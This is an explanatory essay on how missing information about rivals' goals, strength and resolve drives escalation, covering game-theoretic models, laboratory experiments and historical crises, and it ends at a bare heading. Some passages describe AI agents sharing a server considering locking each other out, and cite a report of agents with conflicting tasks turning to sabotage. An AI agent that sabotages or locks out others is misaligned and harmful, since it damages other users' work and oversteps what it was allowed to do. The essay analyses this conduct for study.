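# How incomplete information about other agents leads to escalation in conflict

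## Conflict, escalation and what agents can know about each other

A software agent has spent an hour converting a company's server program from one programming language to another. When it checks the server, the old program is running again and the agent's files are gone. The agent does not know who removed them, why, or whether it was deliberate.

Researchers in game theory, international relations and, more recently, AI safety study how gaps in knowledge like these lead to fights. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a government or an AI system. The agent on the server could restore its files and carry on, ask around, or lock every other account out, but which of these makes sense depends on facts it does not have.

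Locking the others out would be an escalation, meaning a step that raises the harm, or the risk of harm, in an unresolved conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the American research institute RAND, instead defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold some participant considers significant. Under that definition, escalation depends partly on perception, and one side can escalate without knowing it. In *What Is Escalation*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) studied 475 international crises of the past century and counted an act as escalatory if it tended to make the crisis last longer. They point out that scholars have never agreed on which acts escalate, because a threat may provoke one opponent but frighten another into backing down. Their data supported neither the classic theory that toughness deters opponents nor the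 classic theory that it provokes them. Defining escalation by harm leaves that dispute open. It also fits the server case better, because an agent that locks out all its rivals has escalated even if the lockout ends the conflict within a minute.

### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent may not know that another agent is present. Sometimes it is merely uncertain about this, which game theory can model. Milchtaich's *Random-Player Games* defines games in which the number and identity of the players are random, and the players may have to choose without knowing the result. An agent can also be unaware, meaning that it has never considered that a second agent might exist and so assigns the possibility no probability at all, not even a low one. If its files go missing, it looks for the cause among the things it has thought of, such as a faulty backup.

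An agent may know that another agent is present but not know its goal. The other agent might have a conflicting task, the same task, or a standing aim to keep everyone else off the server.

Finally, the agent may not know who caused the damage or whether they meant to, which is the problem of attribution. *Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts on purpose but doesn't realize the enemy will see the act as escalatory, and accidental when someone bombs the wrong target or strays over a border. These can all look alike to the side that suffers the damage.

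Game theorists distinguish incomplete information from imperfect monitoring. Incomplete information means not knowing some fact about the game, such as another player's goals, costs or existence. Imperfect monitoring means seeing other players' past actions only through noisy or ambiguous signs. The economist Harsanyi (1967) made much the same distinction in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, where he warned readers not to confuse ignorance of a game's rules with ignorance of earlier moves. The two problems also have different remedies. A log of who deleted which files would solve the monitoring problem, but an agent reading it might still not know why another agent wanted them gone.

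### A game in which both sides would rather hold back

Two agents, A and B, share a server. At the same moment, each chooses either to hold back or to attack by trying to lock the other out. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first in each cell. Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes by everything the agent cares about.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
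| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents hold back, each finishes its work and gets 4. An agent that attacks alone also finishes, but gets only 3 because it loses the use of the other's work, and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Mutual restraint is therefore best for both, but each would rather attack than be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can leave to chase a hare.

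If both agents know the whole table, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, because an agent that switched to attack would drop from 4 to 3. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to restraint would drop from 2 to 0. Full information therefore makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, since A still has to expect B to hold back. If A puts probability *q* on restraint by B, holding back is worth 4*q* and attacking is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. At even odds, attacking is better for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition for an equilibrium to be "risk-dominant", as mutual attack is here.

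Even so, it is hard to see why two sensible agents who both know the table, and know that the other knows it, would settle for 2 each when they could get 4 each. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) make this point about arms races in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. The political scientist Robert Jervis had analysed the arms race as a stag hunt in 1978, and he put part of the blame on governments' failure to understand their own situation. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments reason perfectly well but cannot be sure that the other side's payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

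Now change one number. Let an agent that attacks alone get 5 instead of 3. If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 4 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attack is better either way, the same goes for B, and so both attack and end up with 2 apiece although both would prefer 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford entry notes, the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A could learn everything there is to know about B and would still attack. (If the two meet again and again, the prospect of later reward or punishment can bring restraint back. In a single round there is no later.)

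Players in the prisoner's dilemma fight because of what they want and the moves open to them, while a fight in the stag hunt has to come from what the players expect of each other. Missing information alone therefore causes a fight only if two agents can safely hold back when they know each other's goals but attack without that knowledge, with their own goals and reasoning unchanged.

It is not always obvious which game a real conflict resembles. People often describe Thomas Hobbes's "war of every man against every man" as a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, think this misreads Hobbes, who held that most people would choose peace if they could count on others to do the same, but that they can't count on this because nobody can tell the wicked from the righteous. But in an earlier paper, they concede that where striking first brings a large advantage, the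 payoffs probably are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Better information would not help in that case.

### Harsanyi's lottery

A may not know B's payoff from attacking alone. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* models this by giving each player a private "hostility" parameter. In one version of the model, most players behave as in a stag hunt, but those with very high hostility, called hostile types, prefer to attack whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, countries are uncertain about the situation rather than the other side's character. They get noisy signals about how much a one-sided attack would gain, so they are never quite sure which of the two games they are in.

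Reasoning about an opponent whose payoffs are unknown seems to have no end. A's choice depends on what A thinks B's payoffs are. It also depends on what A thinks B believes about A's payoffs, since even a peaceful B is dangerous if it is frightened. It then depends on what A thinks B thinks A believes about B's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of earlier work on games with incomplete information.

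Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding an imaginary move at the start of the game. Before anyone acts, a lottery assigns each player a type, which consists of private facts, such as the player's goals or costs, to which others can only assign probabilities. Harsanyi's own example is a price war between two firms. One pair of chance events determines each firm's costs and finances, and another pair determines how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees only its own draw, but both know the odds of every combination. A type therefore includes what a player believes as well as what it wants, and *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) accordingly defines it as all of a player's private information. The regress doesn't start because every belief about another player's beliefs follows from the same set of odds. Players who were uncertain about the rules of their game now know the rules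 but haven't seen the outcome of every chance move.

The device covers uncertainty about an agent's abilities as well as its goals. Suppose A does not know whether B has the administrator rights it would need to lock anyone out. Harsanyi treats an action that a player cannot take as one that would give it a disastrous payoff, so A's uncertainty about what B can do becomes uncertainty about B's payoffs.

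What remains is to say how reasonable players act after the lottery. The lecture notes *Bayesian Equilibrium* list the parts of the game: players, the actions open to each, possible types, payoffs and beliefs. A strategy names an action for every type a player might turn out to be. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each type of each player does best given its beliefs and the others' strategies. In symbols, for two players, A's type *t* picks the action *a* that maximises

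Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*a*, *s*(*t*′), *t*, *t*′),

where the sum runs over B's possible types *t*′, *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability A gives each of them, *s*(*t*′) is what that type of B does, and *u* is A's payoff.

Suppose the lottery in the server game makes each agent hostile with probability *h*, independently of the other. Hostile agents get 5 for attacking alone, so they always attack. Peaceful agents have the stag hunt payoffs. If every peaceful agent holds back, a peaceful A meets restraint with probability 1 − *h*, and holding back is its better choice only if that probability is above two-thirds. So when *h* is below one-third, there is an equilibrium in which peaceful agents hold back. When *h* is above one-third, the only equilibrium is for everyone to attack. At *h* = 0.4, both agents are peaceful 36 percent of the time, yet they attack each other. If each had known the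 other's type, both could have held back and received 4.

One in three is a high proportion of hostile agents. But a model with only two types of agent is crude, and it understates how far a little suspicion can spread when agents vary in how hostile they are.

Beliefs also move. The probability an agent starts with is its prior, and Bayes's rule tells it how to update on evidence. Say A's prior that B is hostile is 0.1, comfortably inside the peaceful range, and then A's files vanish. Suppose a hostile B would delete them nine times in ten, and a peaceful B, through some blunder or side effect, one time in ten. The updated probability that B is hostile is

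(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5,

and attack is now A's best choice. If B was in fact peaceful and merely clumsy, A has made no error of reasoning. It drew the right conclusion from an ambiguous sign. This is how trouble with attribution feeds trouble about goals, and a log that traced the deletion to a broken script could have stopped it.

Harsanyi's lottery, which assigns players their private information, is a fiction. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, points out that players who are ignorant of each other's goals differ in important ways from players who have not observed a real chance move, even though the same mathematics can describe both. A real draw has odds that players can know, but there is no such draw between two governments or two AI agents from different companies, so it is an assumption that both sides start from the same odds. Harsanyi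 made this assumption for most of his theory and treated players with inconsistent beliefs separately. The lottery model fits unawareness even less well, because a player cannot assign odds to a possibility it has never thought of.

### Knowing that the other knows

The model also assumes that the odds and the payoffs for each type are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This is a much stronger assumption than that each player knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, but each believes that she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but each student now knows that the others know too.

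Two agents, A and B, can end up in conflict even if both are peaceful and each knows that the other is. If A suspects that B is unsure whether A is peaceful, A has reason to fear that B will attack as a precaution, and so has a reason to attack first. Private reassurance may therefore not be enough to prevent an attack.

### Goals in order

Misalignment can also explain conflict between AI agents. An AI agent is misaligned when its goals or dispositions differ from what its developer or user intends. For example, an agent that cared about finishing its task regardless of the harm to others, when its user wanted no such thing, might lock out its rivals no matter how much it knew about them. But agents can have conflicting goals without being misaligned, because two users can want incompatible things and each agent can faithfully pursue what its user wants.

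Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system, even when one organisation controls them all. One cause they list is false assumptions about what other agents know or want. An agent may make such an assumption because it lacked the facts or because it reasoned badly from them, and only the first is a problem of information. The same ambiguity applies to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes agents that received incompatible tasks, did not at first know of each other, and turned to sabotage. Anthropic calls such behaviour misaligned, and also concludes that aligning each agent does not ensure that they will coordinate.

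The two peaceful agents at *h* = 0.4 show that, in theory, escalation can arise even among agents whose goals and reasoning are sound. Whether people, states and AI systems actually fight because they lack information about each other is an empirical question. The natural test is to give them the missing facts without changing their goals and see whether they stop fighting.

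## Unknown goals: how a small chance of a hostile opponent spreads fear

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described an armed homeowner who finds an armed burglar in his house. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to shoot only because he thinks the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

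The idea is much older than Schelling. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) traces it to Thucydides, who thought Sparta went to war because the growth of Athens frightened it. In the 1970s Robert Jervis worked it out in detail as the spiral model. One state arms because it feels unsafe, its neighbour takes the weapons as a sign of hostility and arms too, and the first state feels less safe than before. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later blamed the First World War partly on such a spiral.

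Jervis attributed escalation partly to errors of judgment, but in 1997 the political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model in which it can happen without them. Some states in the model are greedy and want war, the others want only security, and no state can be sure which kind it faces. As in the server game, a small suspicion does no harm. Kydd later concluded that spirals between two states that want only security probably make up a small share of observed conflicts.

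Baliga and Sjöström reached a much gloomier result in their 2004 paper on arms races. Their main change was to let hostility vary by degree instead of sorting players into hostile and peaceful.

### From one in twenty to everyone

Two players each decide whether to attack or hold back, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. (Baliga and Sjöström write about building new weapons, but the same payoffs can describe an attack.) Attacking costs a player *c*, which covers money, risk and any moral reluctance. Each player knows its own *c* but not the other's. A player that attacks while the other holds back gains *m*, and a player that holds back while the other attacks loses *d*. One player's payoffs are therefore:

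| | Other attacks | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Hold back** | −*d* | 0 |

Suppose a player thinks that the other will attack with probability *p*. Attacking is then worth (1 − *p*)*m* − *c* on average, and holding back is worth −*pd*. Attacking is at least as good if

*c* ≤ *m* + *p*(*d* − *m*).

Players attack if their costs are below the threshold on the right-hand side. If *p* is zero, the threshold is *m*. Players with costs below *m* are the hostile types, because they would attack even an opponent that was certain to hold back. As *p* rises towards 1, the threshold rises towards *d*.

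Let *d* be 10 and *m* be 0.4, and let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5 percent of players have costs below 0.4, so in nine pairs out of ten, neither player is hostile and each would do best if both held back.

A player with a cost of 0.7 isn't hostile and would leave a peaceful opponent alone. But it knows that at least 5 percent of opponents will attack whatever happens, which puts the threshold at 0.4 + 0.05 × 9.6 = 0.88. So it attacks, and so does everyone else with a cost up to 0.88, which is 11 percent of players. Every other player can work this out too, so they know the chance of being attacked is at least 11 percent. That raises the threshold to 1.46, which brings in more players, and so on.

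| Rounds of reasoning after the first | Threshold, costs 0 to 8 | Share attacking | Threshold, costs 0 to 12 | Share attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 5% | 0.40 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 11% | 0.72 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 18% | 0.98 | 8% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 27% | 1.18 | 10% |
| 5 | 3.97 | 50% | 1.48 | 12% |
| 8 | 8.32 | 100% | 1.73 | 14% |
| no limit | | 100% | 2.00 | 17% |

After eight further rounds, the threshold exceeds the highest possible cost, so everyone attacks. This is the game's only Bayesian equilibrium. Even a player with a cost of 7.9 is right to attack, because its opponent is certain to attack and it would lose 10 by holding back.

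Making hostile players rarer doesn't help much. If *m* is 0.04, only one player in two hundred is hostile, but everyone still attacks after seventeen further rounds instead of eight.

A wider spread of costs does help. The right half of the table keeps *d* and *m* the same but spreads costs evenly between 0 and 12. The threshold still rises, but in ever smaller steps, and never passes 2. One player in six attacks, and in about seven pairs out of ten neither player does.

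The reason is how much each rise in the threshold adds to the next. When costs run from 0 to 8, raising the threshold by 1 brings in another eighth of all players, and the extra danger they pose raises it by a further 1.2. Each rise is larger than the one before, so fear keeps spreading until it reaches every player. When costs run from 0 to 12, the same initial rise brings in only a twelfth of players and raises the threshold by a further 0.8, so each rise is smaller than the one before.

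Baliga and Sjöström state this as a condition on the distribution of costs. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of players whose cost is *c* or less. Then everyone attacks, however small *m* is, if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

They call this the multiplier condition. Imagine a player with cost *c* who expects everyone with a lower cost to attack and everyone else to hold back. By holding back it loses *F*(*c*) × *d* on average, while attacking costs it *c*. If the condition holds at every level, there is always another player for whom attacking is the better choice. If it fails somewhere, the climb can stop there, at least when *m* is small. With costs from 0 to 8, *F*(*c*) × *d* is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds. With costs from 0 to 12 it is only 0.83*c*. (Strictly, Baliga and Sjöström assume that nobody's cost exceeds *d*, so the second example lies outside their model. A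 sixth of its players have costs above 10 and would hold back even if they were sure that an attack was coming.)

The condition can also fail when every cost is below *d*. Suppose costs are again below 8 and 5 percent of players are hostile, but everyone else has a cost between 4 and 8. The hostile players still raise the threshold to 0.88. Because nobody has a cost between 0.4 and 4, nobody joins them and the threshold stops rising. Everyone attacking is still an equilibrium, but there is now a peaceful one as well.

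A few hostile players start the spread of fear, but it continues only if there are enough players who are almost hostile, enough who are slightly less hostile than those, and so on. This makes the result hard to apply to a real conflict, because an analyst who knew that 5 percent of governments were bent on war would still not know whether the other 95 percent had reason to fear each other.

### Whose goals are unknown

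Fear spreads this way only if each player is unsure of the other's cost. Suppose B's cost is 4 and both players know it, while A's cost is still private and spread evenly from 0 to 8. If A expects B to hold back, A attacks only if it is hostile. B therefore faces a 5 percent chance of attack, which gives it a threshold of 0.88. B's cost is above that threshold, so B holds back. Making B's cost known to both players cuts the chance of an attack from 100 percent to 5 percent, even though A is the player who might be hostile.

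Strong suspicion of one side, by contrast, is enough to make both sides attack in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The model has just two types, hostile and normal, as in the server game. If everyone knows that A is normal but A thinks that B is probably hostile, A attacks as a precaution. B can foresee this, so it attacks too, even if it is normal.

Fear can spread less when one side sees what the other has done before it chooses. In the server game with 40 percent hostile agents, peaceful agents attacked each other when neither could see the other's move. Now suppose A moves first and B watches. If A attacks, B attacks back, and A gets 2. If A holds back, a peaceful B does the same, so A gets 4 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. That averages 2.4, more than the 2 it gets by attacking, so a peaceful A holds back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that when the first mover's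 mistrust is low and the second mover rarely misreads what it sees, there is no equilibrium in which normal players fight from the start. In the arms-race example with costs from 0 to 8, someone attacks in every pair when both sides choose at once, but in only about one pair in nine when they take turns.

This works only if B can still hit back. If A's first move leaves B permanently unable to respond, A gets 3 by attacking, which is better than 2.4, so taking turns makes no difference. Schelling's homeowner is in this position, since whoever is shot first may well be unable to shoot back.

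### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

Deterrence theory holds that weapons keep the peace by making an attack too harmful to the attacker. In *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) asked whether this is still true when fear is one of the motives for attack. They compared two settings. In one, both sides know everything about their situation. In the other, which they call strategic risk, the two sides have different information about it, so neither can be sure what the other will do.

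With complete information, weapons always help keep the peace. In a companion paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that two countries that face each other repeatedly can stay at peace if each values continued peace more than a surprise attack. This condition doesn't depend on how much the victim of an attack would lose, because in a peaceful equilibrium neither country expects to be attacked. The only motive that threatens peace is therefore predatory, meaning an attack for gain.

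Under strategic risk, each side has to allow for the possibility that the other will attack, so the loss it would suffer as the victim affects its decision. That potential loss creates a preemptive motive, which is to attack first to avoid being attacked. Weapons can strengthen this motive while weakening the predatory one, which is to attack for gain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that, under strategic risk, more weapons can make peace easier to keep at some levels of armament and harder at others.

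The arms-race example shows how preemption works. With costs spread from 0 to 12, about 17 percent of players attack when *d* is 10. If better weapons raise *d* to 11 and change nothing else, the share rises to 29 percent. At 12, everyone attacks. If both players had known each other's costs and neither was hostile, mutual restraint would have been an equilibrium in all three cases. Real weapons would presumably also make it more costly to attack a well-armed opponent, which would discourage attacks.

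A little private uncertainty can be enough to produce this kind of effect. In a 1993 model by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, players see the true payoffs with a little noise. Under certain conditions they all choose the risk-dominant action, which is attack in the server game. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, players learn nothing about each other's costs, and the result comes from how widely those costs vary.

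### What the players have to believe

All the players in the arms-race model start from the same odds, which are common knowledge but do not have to be correct. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in their own model it makes no difference whether the probability of a hostile opponent is the true one or only what the other side believes. If no player in the 0-to-8 example were hostile, but everyone believed that 5 percent were and knew that everyone else believed it, they would all still attack.

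Such beliefs may have little to do with the actual opponent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research finding that exposure to ethnic conflict in Uganda in the early 2000s lowered people's general trust in others. Someone who has been through a war may reasonably expect another, but their distrust can extend to people who had no part in it.

If the two sides start with different beliefs about the likely costs, one may attack while the other holds back. Suppose A believes that costs run from 0 to 12, B believes that they run from 0 to 8, and each assumes that the other shares its belief. If A's cost is 5, A holds back, but B attacks whatever its own cost is. A loses 10 because it was wrong about what B believes, even though its reasoning was sound.

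A second premise is that fear makes players more aggressive. In the threshold formula, a higher *p* raises the threshold only because *d* is greater than *m*. If a player gained more by attacking a passive opponent than it lost by being passive under attack, the threshold would fall as *p* rose, and a player that expected an attack would be more inclined to back off. Two drivers heading straight at each other are in this position, since each wants to keep going only if the other will swerve. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that each side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage, and that otherwise expecting a fight makes each side more cautious. In the second case, the danger comes from rivals who think the other will give way, and reassuring them could make things worse.

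The argument also requires players to reason through many steps. The player with a cost of 7.9 attacks because it has thought through what players with slightly lower costs will do, who have thought about players with slightly lower costs than theirs, and so on for eight rounds. Probably few people reason this far. If everyone stopped after two rounds, 18 percent would attack, which is more than three times the hostile share but far from everyone. However, players can reach the same result with less reasoning. If they met a new opponent every day and responded only to how often people had attacked the day before, the threshold would rise by exactly the steps in the table.

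### Fear in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether people behave anything like this. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which nobody can make money by attacking. Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and have one minute in which they may press a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. If neither presses, both keep the full 1,500 yen.

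A spiteful player might still press, just to come out ahead. Another version of the experiment measured spite by giving only one of the two players a button. One person in 26 pressed it, compared with half of the players when both had a button, according to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a replication that also summarizes the earlier results.

Pressing loses a player 100 yen if the other player holds back, but gains 450 yen on average if the other presses and both are equally fast, because the player wins the race half the time. A player who cares only about money should therefore press if the chance that the other will press is above about 18 percent. Half of the players pressed, so pressing was the better choice. Yet only about 4 percent pressed when they had nothing to fear. If everyone had known how rare spite was, and had known that everyone else knew, they could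 all have safely held back.

This looks a lot like the spiral model, but it leaves two questions open. The first is why people feared each other. They may have guessed that others would be afraid, as in Baliga and Sjöström's contagion, or they may have overestimated how spiteful others were. The second is whether information about an opponent's goals would stop people from attacking. The experiment shows that fear leads people to attack, but taking away one player's button removes the danger itself without telling the other player anything about its opponent's goals. Testing the effect of information would require a different experiment.

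The replication used 176 Japanese students and smaller stakes. Each started with 1,000 yen, and an attack took away 500. With these stakes, pressing breaks even at a one-in-three chance of being attacked. Only 19 percent of the students pressed, so those who did lost money on average. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* suggests that the attack rate fell because there was less to be afraid of. The threshold formula also predicts fewer attacks when *d* falls, but confirming this explanation would require varying the damage within a single experiment.

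The same students had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They attacked members of their own group as often as members of the other group. Simunovic and colleagues had found much the same in 2013, when 29 percent attacked members of their own group and 32 percent attacked members of the other. So a label based on taste in paintings did not make an opponent more frightening, although the label of a real enemy might.

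A replication in China gave a messier result. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, analysed the choices of 140 students. As expected, more of them attacked when both players had a button (57 percent) than when only they did (32 percent). Students who faced a possible attack also reported much more worry about one, 4.9 against 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the 32 percent attacked someone who could not harm them. The instructions may partly explain this, because they asked players to protect their capital and described the button as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss, even when the other player had no button.

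Experiments can separate fear from malice more cleanly by offering people protection that does little or no harm. Liu and colleagues had their students play again with an extra blue button, which cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack. The red button cost the victim 100. Among students who could be attacked, 46 percent chose blue and 13 percent chose red. In *War or Peace?*, students in the United States, China and Japan played the original game against people from each of the three countries, and most of those who had attacked switched to a defensive button when they got the chance. When Japanese students faced Chinese opponents, however, 24 percent stuck with the attack.

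Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) included the defensive option from the start and removed the race to press first. Each of their 1,153 Japanese participants had 500 points and could pay 100 to take 400 from the other player, pay 100 to block an attack, or do nothing. About 13 percent attacked, and between 42 and 48 percent defended, depending on whether the game described the opponent as Japanese or as an immigrant. That difference was not statistically significant by the standard they had set in advance. Attacking offered no protection in this game, so the 13 percent is a rough measure of hostility or confusion. Blocking would break even only if the chance of attack were 25 percent, so nearly half of the participants paid about twice what blocking was worth. This suggests that they either overestimated the danger or strongly disliked risk.

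Fear does not explain every result. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and three-person groups play against each other. They expected the most attacks against groups, because earlier research had found that people fear groups more than individuals. Instead, groups facing a single person attacked most often.

### Longer games and bigger losses

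All of these games last a single round. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), pairs of players built up earnings over many rounds. In any round a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. In a later paper, Abbink reports that fear led up to 80 percent of the players to strike.

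The later paper, *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), added weapons. In each of 12 rounds, 228 Australian students could buy a "rocket" for one dollar, and in each of 13 rounds they could pay $1.50 to strike. A strike worked only if the striker had more rockets. If both players had the same number, it ruined both, and if the striker had fewer, it ruined only the striker. Since rockets and strikes cost money and earned nothing, players who cared only about money, and knew that the others did too, would have bought no rockets and attacked nobody.

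In the basic version, one player struck in 13 of 29 pairs. Most strikes came as soon as one player got a single rocket ahead. Three came in the final round, when there was nothing left to fear, so spite seems to have played some part. Some players may also have struck to avoid paying for more rockets. When one player started half a rocket ahead, strikes rose to 21 of 30 pairs. This need not contradict Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who had shown that unequal strength can help to keep the peace. Fifteen of the 21 strikes happened when the players were only half a rocket apart, a dangerous gap because the player behind could soon take the lead. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets.

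Abbink and colleagues also ran a version in which players could not see each other's rockets. Players bought about as many as before, but strikes fell to 3 of 29 pairs, and one of those was a mistake. In 16 of the pairs, one player was ahead at some point and could have struck safely, but neither player knew it. These players still had a reason to attack because they did not know their opponent's goals, but not knowing the opponent's strength gave them a reason to hold back.

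## Unknown stakes and resolve: how far rivals push before one gives way

The players in these games could attack or hold back, but could not offer each other a deal. Most real rivals can, which makes their fights harder to explain. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so rational rivals should look for a settlement that avoids the damage, as Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

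Suppose two people have to divide $100. Instead of agreeing on a split, they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A win a fight with probability *p*, and let fighting reduce A's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>. A fight is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both therefore do better than fighting under any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range widens as fighting becomes more destructive.

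The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks that rivals can usually get around an indivisible prize with side payments or by taking turns. (The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Nobody seems to have proposed alternating kings, but he puts this down to convention and domestic politics.)

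To explain a war, it isn't enough to show that both sides expected to gain more than they would lose. Fearon objects to the spiral model for the same reason. Fear may explain why a state wants to attack, but not why it failed to get a deal first. He finds two reasons convincing for why rational states might fail to reach one. One is a commitment problem, where a deal both sides would like fails because one side could gain by breaking it later. The other is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it.

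### A demand worth the risk

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a fight. A makes a single demand, and B can accept it or fight. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1. It reduces B's payoff by either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only B knows which.

By fighting, a low-cost B gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it accepts any demand up to 0.6. A high-cost B gets only 0.1, so it accepts any demand up to 0.9. A has two demands worth considering:

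| A demands | B's cost is 0.1 | B's cost is 0.4 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts, A gets 0.6 | B accepts, A gets 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | B fights, A gets 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.65 |

The higher demand is better for A on average, although it leads to war half the time. If A knew B's cost, it would demand 0.6 from a low-cost B and 0.9 from a high-cost B, and they would never fight. A's goals and reasoning are the same whether or not it knows B's cost, so the missing information alone causes the war.

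A accepts some risk of war in return for a better deal, even though neither side is hostile or afraid of a surprise attack. A would do better to demand 0.6 if the chance of a high-cost B were below 40 percent, or if fighting cost A more than 0.2. Fearon proves more generally that when B's cost can take any value within a range, there is always some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. The two people dividing $100 in this example fight although both know the odds are even, but disagreement about strength can also prevent a settlement. If both were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. Fearon points out that two perfectly rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same odds. If they disagree,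 either one knows something the other doesn't, or at least one has reasoned badly.

### Why B can't just tell A

A's ignorance causes the war, but B can't remove it just by stating its cost of fighting, because B would claim a low cost whether or not that was true. A high-cost B keeps 0.4 if A mistakes it for a low-cost B, but only 0.1 if A knows the truth. Fearon proves that statements B can make at no loss to itself change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not pick its demand at random.

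A signal can be convincing if it requires a sacrifice that a less determined opponent would be unwilling to make. Here a high-cost B stands to gain 0.3 by passing for a low-cost one, so the sacrifice would have to be worth more than 0.3 to it. Actions that create a real danger of war, such as mobilising troops, can meet this requirement, because a side that is more willing to fight has less to fear from them. However, these actions may start a war even when they are meant to prevent one caused by misunderstanding.

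In this example, a low-cost B would not give up anything to signal its resolve. It gets 0.4 either way, by accepting a demand of 0.6 if A believes it or by fighting if A does not. B gains nothing from being believed because A makes the only offer and so keeps everything saved by avoiding a fight. If B could make offers too, it would have more reason to prove its resolve.

Fearon's main historical example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to talk that way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how strongly it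 supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Grey, the British foreign secretary, may therefore not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

Rivals may also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. If Russia had known what Japan knew, it might have made concessions. But revealing an advantage lets the enemy prepare for it, which is one reason states rarely publish their war plans.

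The evidence for hidden strength as a cause of war is weaker than the evidence for hidden resolve. If hidden strength were a common cause, leaders who met unexpected firmness should sometimes have concluded that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders in a crisis often change their minds about how willing the other side is to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from military secrets.

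### Holding on until someone gives way

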